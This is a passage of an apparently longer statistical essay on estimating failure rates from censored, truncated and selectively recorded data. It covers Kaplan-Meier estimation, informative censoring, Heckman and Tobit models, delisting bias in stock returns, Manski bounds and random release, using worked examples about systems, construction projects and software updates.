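"Success" therefore needs a time limit. If it means running for 12 months without failing, a system that has reached month 12 has succeeded and one that failed in month 8 has not. A system that its owner switched off in month 5 belongs in neither group. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such records, has been used mainly in medicine and in testing machines.

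### Six systems over twelve months

Suppose a company starts six identical systems. One fails in month 3, the company withdraws another in month 5, a third fails in month 8, and the other three are still running at month 12. The company wants to estimate the share of such systems that would last 12 months.

The estimate depends on how the company counts the withdrawn system. Assuming that it would have lasted gives 4 in 6, or 67 percent. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan Meier Survival Curve* notes that treating everyone who leaves a study early as a long-term survivor makes the estimate too high. Counting the system as a failure gives 50 percent. Leaving it out gives 3 in 5, or 60 percent, but ignores the five months it ran without failing.

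In 1958, Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, described what is now the standard solution. At each failure, one calculates the share of systems under observation that survive it, then multiplies these shares together:

estimated survival to time t = product of (n − d)/n over all failure times up to t

Here n is the number of systems under observation just before a failure time, and d is the number that fail then.

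| Month | Event | Under observation just before | Share surviving | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One fails | 6 | 5/6 | 0.833 |
| 5 | Company withdraws one | 5 | no failure | 0.833 |
| 8 | One fails | 4 | 3/4 | 0.625 |
| 12 | Three still running | 3 | no failure | 0.625 |

The withdrawal does not lower the estimate when it happens, but it leaves four systems under observation instead of five, so the failure in month 8 lowers the estimate more.

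Deleting the two failed systems leaves the company with four records and no failures, so estimated survival is 1 at every month. The method handles unfinished records correctly, but it cannot recover failures that are missing from the data.

Dropping the unfinished records can cause an equally large error in the other direction. In one of Kaplan and Meier's examples, a laboratory starts testing 100 items, of which 30 survive the first year and 15 survive the second. A year later it starts testing another 1,000 items, and 250 survive their only year of testing. The product method gives a two-year survival of 280/1,100 × 15/30, or about 13 percent. Dropping the 250 unfinished records but keeping the 750 failures from the same batch gives 15/850, or less than 2 percent.

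The estimate also stops at the longest observation. After month 12, survival for the six systems could be anything from 0 to 0.625. Even the 12-month figure is rough because there are so few systems, and its standard error is about 0.21.

To evaluate a cutoff, one can calculate separate survival estimates for the cases above and below it. Let h be the share of cases above the cutoff, A their estimated survival and B the survival of the others. Then

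failure capture = h(1 − A) / [h(1 − A) + (1 − h)(1 − B)]

In the construction committee's table, h is 10.5 percent, A is 43 percent and B is 95.5 percent, which gives a failure capture of 60 percent. The committee could therefore estimate failure capture even if some records were unfinished, as long as it had kept the failures and let enough projects above the cutoff continue.

### Why the company withdrew a system

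The estimate of 0.625 effectively assumes that the withdrawn system had the same three-in-four chance of surviving month 8 as the systems still under observation: (3 + 0.75)/6 = 0.625. The 12-month survival of the six would be 0.50 if the company withdrew the system because it was about to fail, and 0.667 if the system would have lasted the year.

Statisticians call censoring independent if cases that leave observation have the same prospects as similar cases that stay. This is plausible if the company withdrew the system because a lease ended, but not if an engineer had noticed a fault. Censoring due to a fault is informative, meaning that the withdrawal is evidence about what would have happened if the system had stayed in use. Kaplan and Meier write that the assumption of independence "deserves careful scrutiny".

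A cutoff causes informative censoring whenever its score predicts failure. The committee withdraws from the projects with the largest overruns, and if overruns predict failure, those projects had worse prospects than the ones it kept. The product method would then overestimate how many projects would last if the committee withdrew from none of them.

No one can tell from the data alone whether censoring is independent. In *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, Tsiatis (1975) supposed that each individual has a separate potential time of death from each possible cause, and that an observer sees only the earliest. The same mathematics applies when the competing events are failure and withdrawal. Tsiatis proved that a model with independent potential times can exactly reproduce any pattern of observed times and causes, so a good fit is no evidence of independence, however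 large the sample.

One of his examples shows how wrong the usual calculation can be. Let T be the time of failure and C the time of withdrawal, with

P(T > t and C > s) = exp(−0.1t − 0.2s − 0.02ts)

Without withdrawals, the share of cases lasting beyond t would be exp(−0.1t), which is 37 percent at t = 10. Someone who assumes that withdrawal is independent of how long a case would have lasted would estimate exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²) even with unlimited data, which is 14 percent at t = 10. The estimate is too low because the cases that leave early tend to be those that would have lasted longest.

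Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, showed that the product method can overestimate or underestimate survival. In their example, a population contains five equally common groups with failure rates in the ratio 1 to 5, and roughly two-thirds of cases leave before failing. True survival is 20 percent. The product method gives 31 percent if the groups most likely to fail are also the most likely to leave, and 9 percent if they are the least likely to leave. Slud and Rubinstein found large errors only when many cases left and their leaving was strongly related to their risk, so a cutoff that stops only a few cases would cause less error.

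Slud and Rubinstein also provide a way to test how much the assumption matters. Let ρ be the risk of failure for a case after it leaves, relative to the risk for cases still under observation. For the six systems, their formula reduces to

estimated 12-month survival = [3 + 3/(3 + ρ)] / 6

| Risk of the withdrawn system relative to the others | Estimated 12-month survival |
|---|---|
| None (ρ = 0) | 0.667 |
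| Half | 0.643 |
| Equal | 0.625 |
| Double | 0.600 |
| Five times | 0.563 |
| Fails at once (ρ unlimited) | 0.500 |

With one withdrawal in six, the most extreme assumptions change the result by 17 percentage points. The range widens as more cases withdraw. Slud and Rubinstein applied the formula to 167 prostate cancer patients who had died of heart attacks, strokes or blocked lung arteries. They counted deaths from heart attacks as failures and the other deaths as censored. At 51 months, survival could be anywhere from 17 to 43 percent with no assumption about ρ, and from 26 to 36 percent if ρ was between one half and two.

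Someone still has to justify the range for ρ, preferably with information about why cases left. Kaplan and Meier suggest dividing cases into groups within which leaving is more nearly unrelated to failure. The company could separate systems with reported faults from the rest. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which explanatory variables overcome Tsiatis's result for two standard families of survival models. This approach replaces the assumption of independence with assumptions about how the variables affect risk.

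### A record without failures

Suppose ten systems have each run for 12 months without failing. The product method estimates a survival of 1, and its usual formula gives a standard error of zero. Taken literally, this would mean that ten systems are enough for the company to be certain that no system will fail in its first 12 months.

A more useful calculation assumes that failures occur at a constant rate. The best estimate of that rate is the number of failures divided by the total running time, which is zero for 120 system-months without a failure. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit is about 3/120, or 0.025 failures per system-month.

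If one system had failed, the best estimate would be 1/120, or about 0.0083 per month. The upper limit would be about 0.040, based on the chi-squared distribution with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom for r failures, as in ReliaWiki's *Exponential Chi-Squared Example*. The estimate is very sensitive to the first failure, while the limit rises by less than 60 percent.

Some engineers report the 50 percent limit, here about 0.0058 per month, as if it were the best estimate. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations* advises caution with this figure. At that rate, a record this long would have an even chance of containing no failures, so the figure comes from the length of the test and not from any observed failure.

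The constant rate is a strong assumption. A company that ran 120 systems for one month each would also have 120 system-months and the same upper limit, but it would have no evidence about the second month. If the systems wear out, the limit could be far too low for month 12.

The limit accounts for chance, but not for missing failures. Suppose a much larger company has 600 systems, with the records of the original six repeated a hundred times. It has 200 failures in 5,200 system-months, a rate of about 0.038 per month. If it deletes the failed systems, 4,100 system-months remain with no failures, which gives an upper limit of 0.0007 per month. That is more than fifty times lower than the rate in the full records, and a larger sample with the same deletions would lower it further.

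### The highest score that a case has withstood

Scores can be censored as well as times. Suppose each construction project has a breaking point, the overrun at which it would collapse. A project that peaked at 30 percent over budget and survived must have had a breaking point above 30 percent, so its highest score is only a lower bound. Treating that score as the breaking point would be like recording a system still running at month 12 as having failed then.

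The product method also works with overruns. In an example with seven projects, five survived, with peak overruns of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 percent, and two collapsed when their overruns reached 35 and 50 percent. Four projects reached 35 percent and one of them collapsed there, so the share that withstood it is 3/4. Two reached 50 percent and one collapsed there, so the share is 1/2. The estimated share of all projects that would withstand an overrun of 50 percent is 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5 percent.

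With only the five survivors, the survival estimate is 100 percent at every overrun observed. Assuming a particular distribution does not help. Suppose each additional percentage point of overrun carries the same risk of collapse, θ. The probability that all five projects withstood their peaks is then exp(−160θ), where 160 is the sum of the peaks. This is largest when θ is zero, so the best estimate is that projects never collapse. Ten times as many similar survivors would give exp(−1,600θ), which favours zero even more strongly.

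Survivors become informative if there is separate evidence about the scores all the cases faced. Suppose 100 cases faced each of three levels of stress.

| Stress | Cases | Survivors | Share of all survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Medium | 100 | 80 | 40% |
| High | 100 | 20 | 10% |

An investigator who sees only the last column cannot tell whether high stress is dangerous or rare. If the investigator also knows that the three levels were equally common, they can infer from the 50, 40 and 10 percent that the chances of surviving are in the ratio 1 to 0.8 to 0.2. If they also know that a third of all cases failed, they can calculate the actual chances as 100, 80 and 20 percent. Wald used the same two kinds of information about bombers, the distribution of hits on all planes and the number of planes lost.

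The breaking-point approach also requires that a case's strength be unrelated to the stress it faces. If the committee gives its hardest sites to its best builders, their survival will make large overruns look safer for other builders than they are.

The score must also measure what the case withstands, not how far it has already failed. In the fair walk that starts at 100 and ends at 0 or 200, every failure has its breaking point at 0, because the game defines failure as reaching 0. An investor who calculated breaking points would learn that no walk breaks before losing everything, which doesn't help them decide whether to leave at 50.

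### Truncated likelihood, Tobit and Heckman's model

Other methods try to reconstruct missing values by assuming a distribution for the whole population. They differ in how much the analyst must know about the cases with missing values.

| Method | Data required | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated likelihood | Recorded values and the rule that removed the others | The distribution of all values and the share that is missing |
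| Tobit | Recorded values and a count of cases beyond a limit | The distribution beyond the limit |
| Heckman's selection model | Recorded values, and explanatory variables for every case | The average over all cases |

Suppose that an archive deletes every project more than 40 percent over budget, and that the remaining projects have an average overrun of 19.8 percent with a standard deviation of 13.9. A truncated likelihood compares each recorded value with the values that could have been recorded:

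likelihood of a recorded value y = f(y) / F(40)

Here f is the density of overruns among all projects, and F(40) is the share of all projects at or below 40 percent. If overruns follow a normal distribution and the archive is large, maximising this likelihood could recover an average of 30 percent and a standard deviation of 20. These estimates would imply that 31 percent of projects are missing.

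That 31 percent comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. If the recorded overruns were instead evenly spread between 0 and 40 percent, they could be a complete set or the lower half of a population evenly spread between 0 and 80. The likelihood of each recorded value is 1/40 in both cases, so no amount of data below 40 could distinguish the two.

Late entry is a kind of truncation that can be corrected without assuming a shape for the distribution of failure times. Suppose the company finds a register of six more systems, each of which entered at the age of six months and was still running at 12 months. Any similar system that failed before six months never entered the register. Kaplan and Meier's method can include the new systems from month 6 onwards. Ten systems are then under observation just before the failure in month 8, and estimated survival is 5/6 × 9/10, or 0.75. Counting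 the new systems from month 0 would inflate the estimate to 11/12 × 9/10, or 0.825, because it would include their first six months, when a failure would have kept them out of the data. The same adjustment would help with funds that start reporting late, if the database records when they joined.

The Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, is for data in which the cases beyond a limit are still on the list. Suppose the archive keeps every project but writes "over 40" in place of any larger overrun. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the likelihood is

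[product of (1/σ)φ((y − μ)/σ) over recorded overruns] × [1 − Φ((40 − μ)/σ)]ᴺ

where N is the number of projects marked "over 40", φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Analysts usually let μ depend on explanatory variables, such as the size of the project.

The archive now shows that 31 percent of projects exceeded the limit, and this figure doesn't depend on the assumed distribution. The normal assumption affects only the estimate of how far they exceeded it. With a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 20, their average overrun would be about 53 percent. If very large overruns are more common than under a normal distribution, the true average could be much higher.

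Neither method fits the committee's original problem. The committee's files leave out failed projects, and a project can fail with any overrun at the halfway point, so there is no limit such as 40 to put into the formula.

The economist James Heckman's selection model is closer to what the committee needs, because it describes the chance that a case enters the data as well as the value recorded. In its simplest form,

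average recorded value = m + c × φ(z)/Φ(z)

Here m is the average over all cases and Φ(z) is the probability that a case is recorded. The number c measures how the unexplained parts of the value and of the selection vary together, and is negative if high values make a case less likely to be recorded. The usual procedure first estimates z from a list of all cases, recorded or not, then estimates m and c from the recorded values.

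Suppose property prices collapse in some towns after the committee's projects have passed the halfway point. Half of the projects in those towns succeed, compared with 90 percent elsewhere. Among the successful projects, the average overrun at the halfway point is 18.0 percent in the towns with a collapse and 27.1 percent elsewhere. The values of φ(z)/Φ(z) are 0.798 and 0.195. Solving the two equations gives c of about −15 and m of about 30 percent. Outside the affected towns, the failed projects must then have an average overrun of about 56 percent, since 0.9 × 27.1 + 0.1 × 56 is about 30.

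The committee would have learned something about the failed projects' scores without seeing any of those projects. But it needs a list of every project it began, and a variable that affects success but not overruns at the halfway point. The fall in prices qualifies only if it was unrelated to the projects' earlier overruns. If weak builders had gathered in the affected towns, their projects would have had different overruns even without selection, and the committee would mistake this difference for an effect of selection. It cannot tell from the successful projects' files whether this happened.

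Without such a variable, the result depends on the exact curve of φ(z)/Φ(z). The committee might use project size, which probably affects both overruns and success. The ratio falls almost in a straight line, from 1.14 at z = −0.5 to 0.80 at z = 0 and 0.51 at z = 0.5, so ordinary data can hardly separate its effect from a direct effect of size on overruns.

The assumed shape also matters more when most cases are missing. Suppose only 10 percent of projects succeeded in one group of towns and 20 percent in another, with m and c as before. The successful projects would have average overruns of 3.7 and 9.0 percent. The normal model would correctly give an average of 30 percent for all projects. A straight line through the two averages, extended to a success rate of 100 percent, would give 52 percent.

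### Calibrating with unfinished outcomes

Recent methods combine survival analysis with conformal prediction, the approach behind the rank rule for successes. They model the chance that each case remains under observation, so they don't have to assume how lifetimes are distributed.

Candès, Lei and Ren (2021), in *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, calculate a lower bound on a new patient's lifetime that holds for a chosen share of patients, such as 90 percent. The simplest approach treats every observed time as a lifetime. This bound is valid, because nobody's lifetime is shorter than the time they were observed alive, but it can be much too low. If lifetimes and censoring times are exponential and censoring happens four times as fast as death, the bound is only a fifth of the best possible one. Candès and colleagues prove that assuming only that censoring is independent of lifetime, given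 the patients' characteristics, is not enough to avoid this problem.

One solution is to keep only patients who were due to be observed for at least some minimum time, even if they died sooner. This requires knowing when observation would have ended for every patient, as in a study with a fixed closing date. The remaining patients may differ from the original population, so the method reweights them. Suppose two types of patient are equally common, and planned observation is long enough for 80 percent of the first type and 40 percent of the second. Weights of 0.75 for the first and 1.5 for the second restore the original balance. The coverage is approximately right if either the model of censoring or the model of survival is accurate.

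Similar weighting can estimate the failure rate below a cutoff. Each observed failure counts as 1 divided by the chance that the case would still be under observation then. Among the six systems, the failure in month 3 counts as 1. Five systems were still running when the company withdrew one in month 5, so the chance of still being observed after that was 4/5, and the failure in month 8 counts as 1.25. The weighted total is 2.25 failures among six systems, or 37.5 percent, which matches Kaplan and Meier's survival estimate of 0.625.

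*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) uses such weights to choose a cutoff. A survival model estimates each patient's risk of an adverse event within a given number of months, and the method selects patients whose estimated risk is below the cutoff. The method aims to select a group in which no more than 10 percent of patients have the event in that time. For the committee, this would limit failures among the projects it allows to continue, whereas the rank rule limits how many good projects it stops.

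The guarantees assume that censoring is independent of the event after accounting for the patient's recorded characteristics, that new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients, and that every patient had some chance of remaining under observation until the deadline. The researchers fit their models of survival and censoring on separate data.

Sesia and Svetnik also use augmented weights, which add information from patients who left early, based on the survival model's estimate of their chance of having the event before the deadline. In large samples, the augmented weights work if either the survival model or the censoring model is accurate. In simulations where high-risk patients were the most likely to leave, a poor censoring model made the ordinary weights select too many patients who had the event. The augmented weights stayed within the target, but the survival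 model in that test was accurate.

An analyst who calculates a confidence limit at each of 200 possible cutoffs and picks the most permissive one that passes may pick one that passed by luck. In simulations with a three-month deadline, cutoffs chosen this way exceeded the 10 percent target about 19 percent of the time, although each limit should have failed at most 10 percent of the time. A sequential test avoids this problem by starting with a strict cutoff, loosening it step by step and stopping at the first failure. Sesia and Svetnik compare this test with a conformal method that controls the average event rate among the selected patients.

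They applied these methods to 7,000 patients with advanced lung cancer, using 5,000 to train the models, 1,000 to set the cutoff and 1,000 to test it. The table gives averages over 100 random splits for one of the survival models. Each event rate is a range because some test patients left early. The lower figure is the rate if none of those patients had the event before the deadline, and the upper figure is the rate if all of them did.

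| Deadline | No calibration: selected, event rate | Conformal method: selected, event rate | Sequential test: selected, event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 833, 9–12% | 874, 10–12% | 740, 8–11% |
| 3 months | 711, 11–15% | 570, 10–14% | 346, 8–12% |
| 6 months | 501, 17–24% | 140, 10–18% | 17, 9–17% |
| 9 months | 392, 23–34% | 17, 12–26% | 0 |

(The event rates cover only splits in which the method selected someone, while the numbers selected are averages over all splits.)

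Calibration made little difference at two months but a large one later. Without it, the model selected 392 patients at nine months, and at least 23 percent of them had the event. The sequential test selected nobody, which is reasonable when the data cannot identify a group with a risk below 10 percent.

The real data don't fully confirm that the methods met their target, because most of the ranges extend above 10 percent. The conformal method's results at nine months also show a weakness of controlling an average. It selected patients in only 30 percent of the splits, and at least 12 percent of those patients had the event. Counting the empty selections as having no events lowers the average to between 4 and 8 percent. Sesia and Svetnik describe an extreme case in which a method selects nobody in 90 of 100 groups and only patients who have the event in the other ten, yet its average is exactly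 10 percent. They recommend the high-probability methods, such as the sequential test, when few patients are likely to qualify.

All of these calibrations need observed failures. If someone deleted every patient who had the event, the weighted number of failures below any cutoff would be zero, so the estimated event rate would be zero even for a rule that selected everyone.

Weighting requires every patient to have some chance of remaining under observation, and another common kind of record does not meet this requirement. If the committee has stopped every project above 40 percent, there are no completed outcomes above that level that could be weighted to represent the stopped projects.

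## Recovering, sampling or producing the missing failures

The construction committee needs new information about failures because its files don't contain the missing outcomes. Sometimes another organisation has kept those records. If not, the committee can calculate how much the missing cases could change the threshold, let some of them go ahead, or deliberately produce failures where they do little harm.

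### The last return of a delisted stock

Research on American shares often uses the database of the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP). When an exchange delists a stock, shareholders still own it, and their final return depends on what they can get for it afterwards. Shumway (1997), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data*, found that correct final returns were unavailable for most stocks delisted for bankruptcy and other negative reasons since 1962.

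This gap matters because Shumway found that the delistings generally surprised investors, so the last price on the exchange did not already reflect them. He used prices from over-the-counter trading, which takes place between dealers off the exchange, to show that the omitted losses were large. Shumway and Warther (1999), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data*, estimated that a final return of −55 percent corrects the bias for Nasdaq stocks that were delisted for poor performance and have no recorded final return. Earlier researchers had found that small Nasdaq companies earned higher returns than large ones, but after the correction there was no evidence that they ever had.

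The final return assumed for a delisted stock can change a result considerably. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts of 100 stocks. In one month, 99 of them gain 1 percent and an exchange delists the other. Dropping the delisted stock gives a return of 1 percent for the month. Including it gives 0.69 percent if its final return was −30 percent, 0.44 percent if it was −55 percent, and slightly less than zero if shareholders lost everything. If the stock was already 60 percent below its peak, its final drawdown is 72, 82 or 100 percent. A test of a stop-loss at 75 percent would therefore count the failure as caught or missed depending on which return the researcher assumed.

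Researchers still make different assumptions. *The Price of Thought* (2026) uses −30 percent, while *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) cites Shumway's work on the bias but uses −100 percent.

Applying a large loss to every missing return would also be wrong. In the sample of *The Logic of Factor Portfolios* (2026), 89 percent of the missing next-month returns came from mergers, where the final return averaged a 2 percent gain. Only 1 percent came from delistings for poor performance. *The Price of Thought* therefore uses its −30 percent only where the delisting code indicates poor performance. The SAFE Research Datacenter (2025), which prepares a corrected version of the CRSP data, uses recorded final returns where they exist and Shumway and Warther's procedure where they are missing.

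Actual prices, when available, are better than an assumed loss. In *Down and Out in the Stock Market*, Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio (2003) obtained prices for 55 companies that the New York Stock Exchange forced out in 2002. Their shares then traded on the Pink Sheets, a virtually unregulated dealer market. Share prices fell by about half. On the first day, the median gap between dealers' buying and selling prices was 25 percent, so an immediate seller could receive about an eighth less than the midpoint.

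Even this search did not recover everything. Macey and colleagues left out one company with incomplete data and another that hardly traded, and shareholders in a stock that hardly trades may have done worst of all. They also found that the exchange applied its rules inconsistently. It delisted Global Crossing the day after the company filed for bankruptcy, but let Owens Corning trade for more than two years after its filing. Of the 20 companies it delisted for bankruptcy reasons, four never went bankrupt. A researcher who counts every such delisting as a failure is relying on the exchange's judgement of which companies had failed.

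### A hedge fund's unreported month

Hedge funds that stop reporting have no public price to look up. Hodder, Jackwerth and Kolokolova (2014), in *Recovering Delisting Returns of Hedge Funds*, estimated the missing month from funds of funds, which invest in several hedge funds and continue to report when one of them stops. If one knows what a fund of funds holds, then

missing return = (return of the fund of funds − contribution of the funds still reporting) / share invested in the missing fund

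Suppose a fund of funds gains 0.2 percent in a month. It had 6 percent of its money in one hedge fund that has stopped reporting, and the hedge funds that still report contributed 0.5 percentage points. The missing return is (0.2 − 0.5)/0.06, or −5 percent. Because the divisor is small, an error of 0.1 points in the numerator changes the answer by 1.7 points.

Hodder and colleagues did not know what each fund of funds actually held, so they looked for 15 hedge funds whose combined returns matched its returns over 36 months. Their simulations suggested that in about 60 percent of the matches they used, the fund of funds had not held any fund that stopped reporting, which makes the average missing return look too close to the normal return. To correct for this, they multiply the difference between the estimated and the normal return by about 2.4, which also multiplies any remaining error.

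The average missing return for all funds that stopped reporting was not significantly different from the 0.56 percent a month of funds still in the database. Poor performers that gave no clear reason for leaving lost an average of 5.97 percent. Poor performers that announced they were liquidating lost only 0.59 percent, which was not significantly different from the normal return. Before this study, researchers had tried final returns of 0, −50 and −100 percent, and two practitioners had called −50 percent "outrageous". The estimates suggest that −50 percent is far too pessimistic as an average for the first missing month, although individual funds may have lost that much or continued to lose money later.

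Recovered failures can show how many a cutoff would have caught if someone also recovers their scores. Suppose the construction committee learns from court records that 100 of its projects failed, but finds halfway accounts for only 40 of them. If 24 of the 40 were above the cutoff, failure capture is 60 percent for those 40. The other 60 could all have been below the cutoff or all above it, so failure capture for the full 100 is between 24 and 84 percent. Applying the 60 percent to all 100 assumes that a project's overrun did not affect whether its accounts survived.

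### Bounds without guessing the outcomes

The same kind of calculation works for cases that someone withheld. Suppose a software company gives risk scores to 200 candidate updates. It releases the 150 below its cutoff, of which 3 fail, and withholds the other 50. If it had released all 200, at least 3 and at most 53 would have failed, so the failure rate would have been between 1.5 and 26.5 percent. In general, if the company releases a share s and a fraction p of those fail, then

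lowest rate = sp, highest rate = sp + (1 − s)

The width of the range, 1 − s, is the share of cases withheld. Ten times as many updates in the same proportions would give the same range.

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach in work including *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). He recommends starting with the range the data imply without assumptions about the missing outcomes. An analyst can then add assumptions one at a time to show readers how much each one contributes to the conclusion.

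| Assumption about the withheld updates | Failures among the 50 | Failure rate if the company had released all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 50 | 1.5% to 26.5% |
| At least as likely to fail as released ones | 1 to 50 | 2% to 26.5% |
| Between one and five times as likely to fail | 1 to 5 | 2% to 4% |

Almost all of the narrowing comes from the limit of five times, which someone would have to justify with outside evidence.

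The cutoff's performance is even less certain. If none of the withheld updates would have failed, it stopped no failures and 50 of 197 successes (25 percent). If all of them would have failed, it stopped 50 of 53 failures (94 percent) and no successes.

Such a range can still be enough to make a decision. For example, the company might drop its cutoff only if fewer than 1 percent of all updates would fail without it. Since the range starts at 1.5 percent, the company would keep the cutoff.

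### Releasing a random sample

The company could narrow the range without guessing by releasing 10 randomly chosen updates from the 50 it withheld. Suppose 2 of the 10 fail. Each withheld update had a 1 in 5 chance of selection, so each sampled update represents five, and the 2 failures represent about 10 among the 50. Adding the 3 failures among the original releases gives about 13 failures in 200 updates, or 6.5 percent.

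The same kind of weighting gave the failure rate of the six systems in the previous section. Statisticians call it inverse-probability weighting:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of y/π over the released cases

Here N is the number of candidates, y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and π is the chance that the company would release that case. The original 150 releases have π = 1, and the 10 sampled ones have π = 0.2. The weights are essential because an unweighted count of 5 failures in 160 releases would give a failure rate of only 3.1 percent.

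The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If 2 of 10 randomly chosen updates fail, an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the number of failures among the 50 updates is 2 to 26. The next table applies this interval to the quantities that matter for the cutoff.

| Quantity | Range before sampling | Estimate after sampling | 95% interval after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
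| Failure rate with no cutoff | 1.5% to 26.5% | 6.5% | 2.5% to 14.5% |
| Failure capture | 0% to 94% | 77% | 40% to 90% |
| False-stop rate | 0% to 25% | 21% | 14% to 25% |

The ten releases show that the cutoff catches failures and probably also blocks many good updates. The company could not have learned either from the 150 updates it had already released. The intervals describe only these 200 updates, so the next 200 could differ by chance or because the software has changed. If several of the withheld updates belonged to the same product, the ten would also give less information than ten unrelated ones, as in the grouped samples that Noonan analyses.

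The sample has to be random. If engineers choose the ten that look safest, the observed failure rate probably understates the rate among the other forty. The chances of release can differ between updates, as long as the company records them and none is zero. The company might give an update just above the cutoff a 50 percent chance and one far above it only 5 percent, which would reduce the expected number of failures. But a single failure among the updates with a 5 percent chance would count as 20 failures and raise the estimated failure rate by 10 percentage points.

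### Evidence from lenders and judges

Lenders know whether the applicants they accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those they refused would have. They call the attempt to fill this gap reject inference. Jonathan Crook and John Banasik studied it in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (2004), using data from a lender that had accepted nearly everyone, including people it would normally have refused. This let them build a scoring model on the applicants who would normally have been accepted and test it on the whole group.

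The model lost surprisingly little accuracy. Even when a large share of applicants was treated as rejected, accuracy had only modest room to improve, and common methods of inferring the missing outcomes did not achieve that improvement. This is encouraging for lenders who want to rank applicants, but less relevant to a cutoff based only on successes, because the accepted applicants included many who defaulted. A good ranking also does not show how many applicants above a cutoff would default, just as the StopLoss monitor's ranking did not show how many good runs it would stop on a new benchmark.

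Bail data have a similar gap, since nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues analysed more than 750,000 New York City cases in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Courts there assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges released many more defendants than others. This gave the researchers something close to an experiment in which borderline defendants are released at random.

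They took defendants whom lenient judges had released and had an algorithm choose more of them to jail, until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. They knew how all of these defendants had behaved, because a judge had released every one. The algorithm's choices led to fewer failures than those of the stricter judges. In a broader simulation, it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without more crime. ("Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.)

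The broader simulation is weaker evidence than the comparison between judges, because it includes some defendants whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate how these defendants would have behaved if released, using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. If judges had noticed something in the courtroom that was missing from the files, the jailed defendants may have been riskier than the released defendants they were matched with. The comparison between judges largely avoids this problem, but it cannot show what would happen if courts released people whom even the lenient judges jail.

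### When past selection does no harm

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, explain when this kind of hidden knowledge distorts a score. They use "calibrated" for a score whose estimates match what happens, so that 10 percent of the cases with a score of 0.10 turn out positive. If a score is calibrated before selection, its error among the selected cases is

actual rate − score = covariance of outcome and selection / share selected

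where both quantities on the right are for cases with the same score. In one of their examples, 1,000 cases have a score of about 0.10 and 100 are positive. A selector with extra information keeps 200 cases, of which 40 are positive. The covariance is 0.02 and the share selected is 0.2, so the rate among the selected cases is 10 points above the score, at 20 percent.

The other 800 cases include 60 positives, or 7.5 percent. Suppose a positive is a failure, and reviewers withheld the 200 cases and released the 800. A developer who adjusted the score to fit the released cases would lower it from 10 to 7.5 percent. The adjustment would make the score less accurate for cases like the withheld ones, whose true rate was 20 percent.

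Selection does no harm if the covariance is zero at every score. This requires that, once the score is known, the decision provides no further information about the likely outcome. Past decisions meet this condition if they depended only on the recorded score, perhaps with some independent randomness, or if the score already accounted for everything else the selector knew. A bank that follows its credit score mechanically meets it, but a bank whose managers turn away applicants who seem evasive may not. An AI developer that withholds models partly because of expert concerns outside the test score probably does not.

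Meeting the condition does not recover failure capture. If the construction committee always stops projects more than 40 percent over budget and considers nothing else, the failure rate it observes among projects at 30 percent over budget is correct, but it has no outcomes for projects above 40 percent. If it has deleted the files of failed projects, the outcome determined which files remain, so the condition fails at every score.

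Somani and colleagues at Microsoft Ads measured the effect in a large advertising system, where a score estimates whether an ad is relevant to a search. The average error was between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points when the model produced the scores, and about 8 points after filters had removed some of the ads, although the model had not changed. Almost all of the increase arose because, among ads with similar scores, the filters had kept more irrelevant ones than the scores predicted.

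They confirmed the explanation with public click data, where they could control the information available to the selector. In one dataset, selection shifted the average error by 0.4 to 0.8 points when the selector and the score used the same information. When the selector also had information withheld from the score, the shift was about 7 or 8 points, and its direction depended on which cases the selector tended to choose.

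Their remedy is to refit the score using cases that have passed the filters. In a live test in two regions, this reduced the average error just before the ad auction to 3.1 and 2.3 points. Refitting corrects the estimates for ads that the present filters keep, but it would not tell a developer how withheld cases would have turned out. The researchers could measure the whole effect only because they also had relevance judgements for removed ads, and nobody can judge a cancelled building in the same way.

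### Where random release is unacceptable

A bank can accept a few risky applicants because it can afford some defaults. The same experiment is indefensible when a single failure would be catastrophic. Suppose each of ten withheld systems has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Releasing all ten carries a 9.6 percent chance of at least one. Even if nothing goes wrong, the experimenter learns little, because the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 26 percent on the risk of each system.

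Sometimes only a few cases are too dangerous to sample. If the software company rules out 5 of its 50 withheld updates, it can sample from the other 45 and use bounds for those 5. This adds 2.5 percentage points to the width of the range for the overall failure rate, which may be tolerable. But if these few cases account for most of the possible harm, counting them as 5 updates out of 200 understates their importance. The company then has to learn how such updates fail without releasing them.

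### Failures made on purpose

Engineers often produce failures under controlled conditions. In a stress test, they increase the load until something breaks. In fault injection, they introduce a fault into a working system, for example by cutting off a server or changing a line of code, and check whether the safeguards respond. A developer can use scores from these failures to estimate failure capture directly, without waiting for an accident.

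The estimate applies to natural failures only if they resemble the artificial ones. René Just, Darioush Jalali and colleagues tested this for software in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), which compared mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. A mutant is a copy of a program with a small artificial error, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. For 73 percent of the real faults, tests that could detect the fault also detected additional mutants. This supports the use of mutants, but the remaining 27 percent had no such counterpart among the commonly used kinds of mutant.

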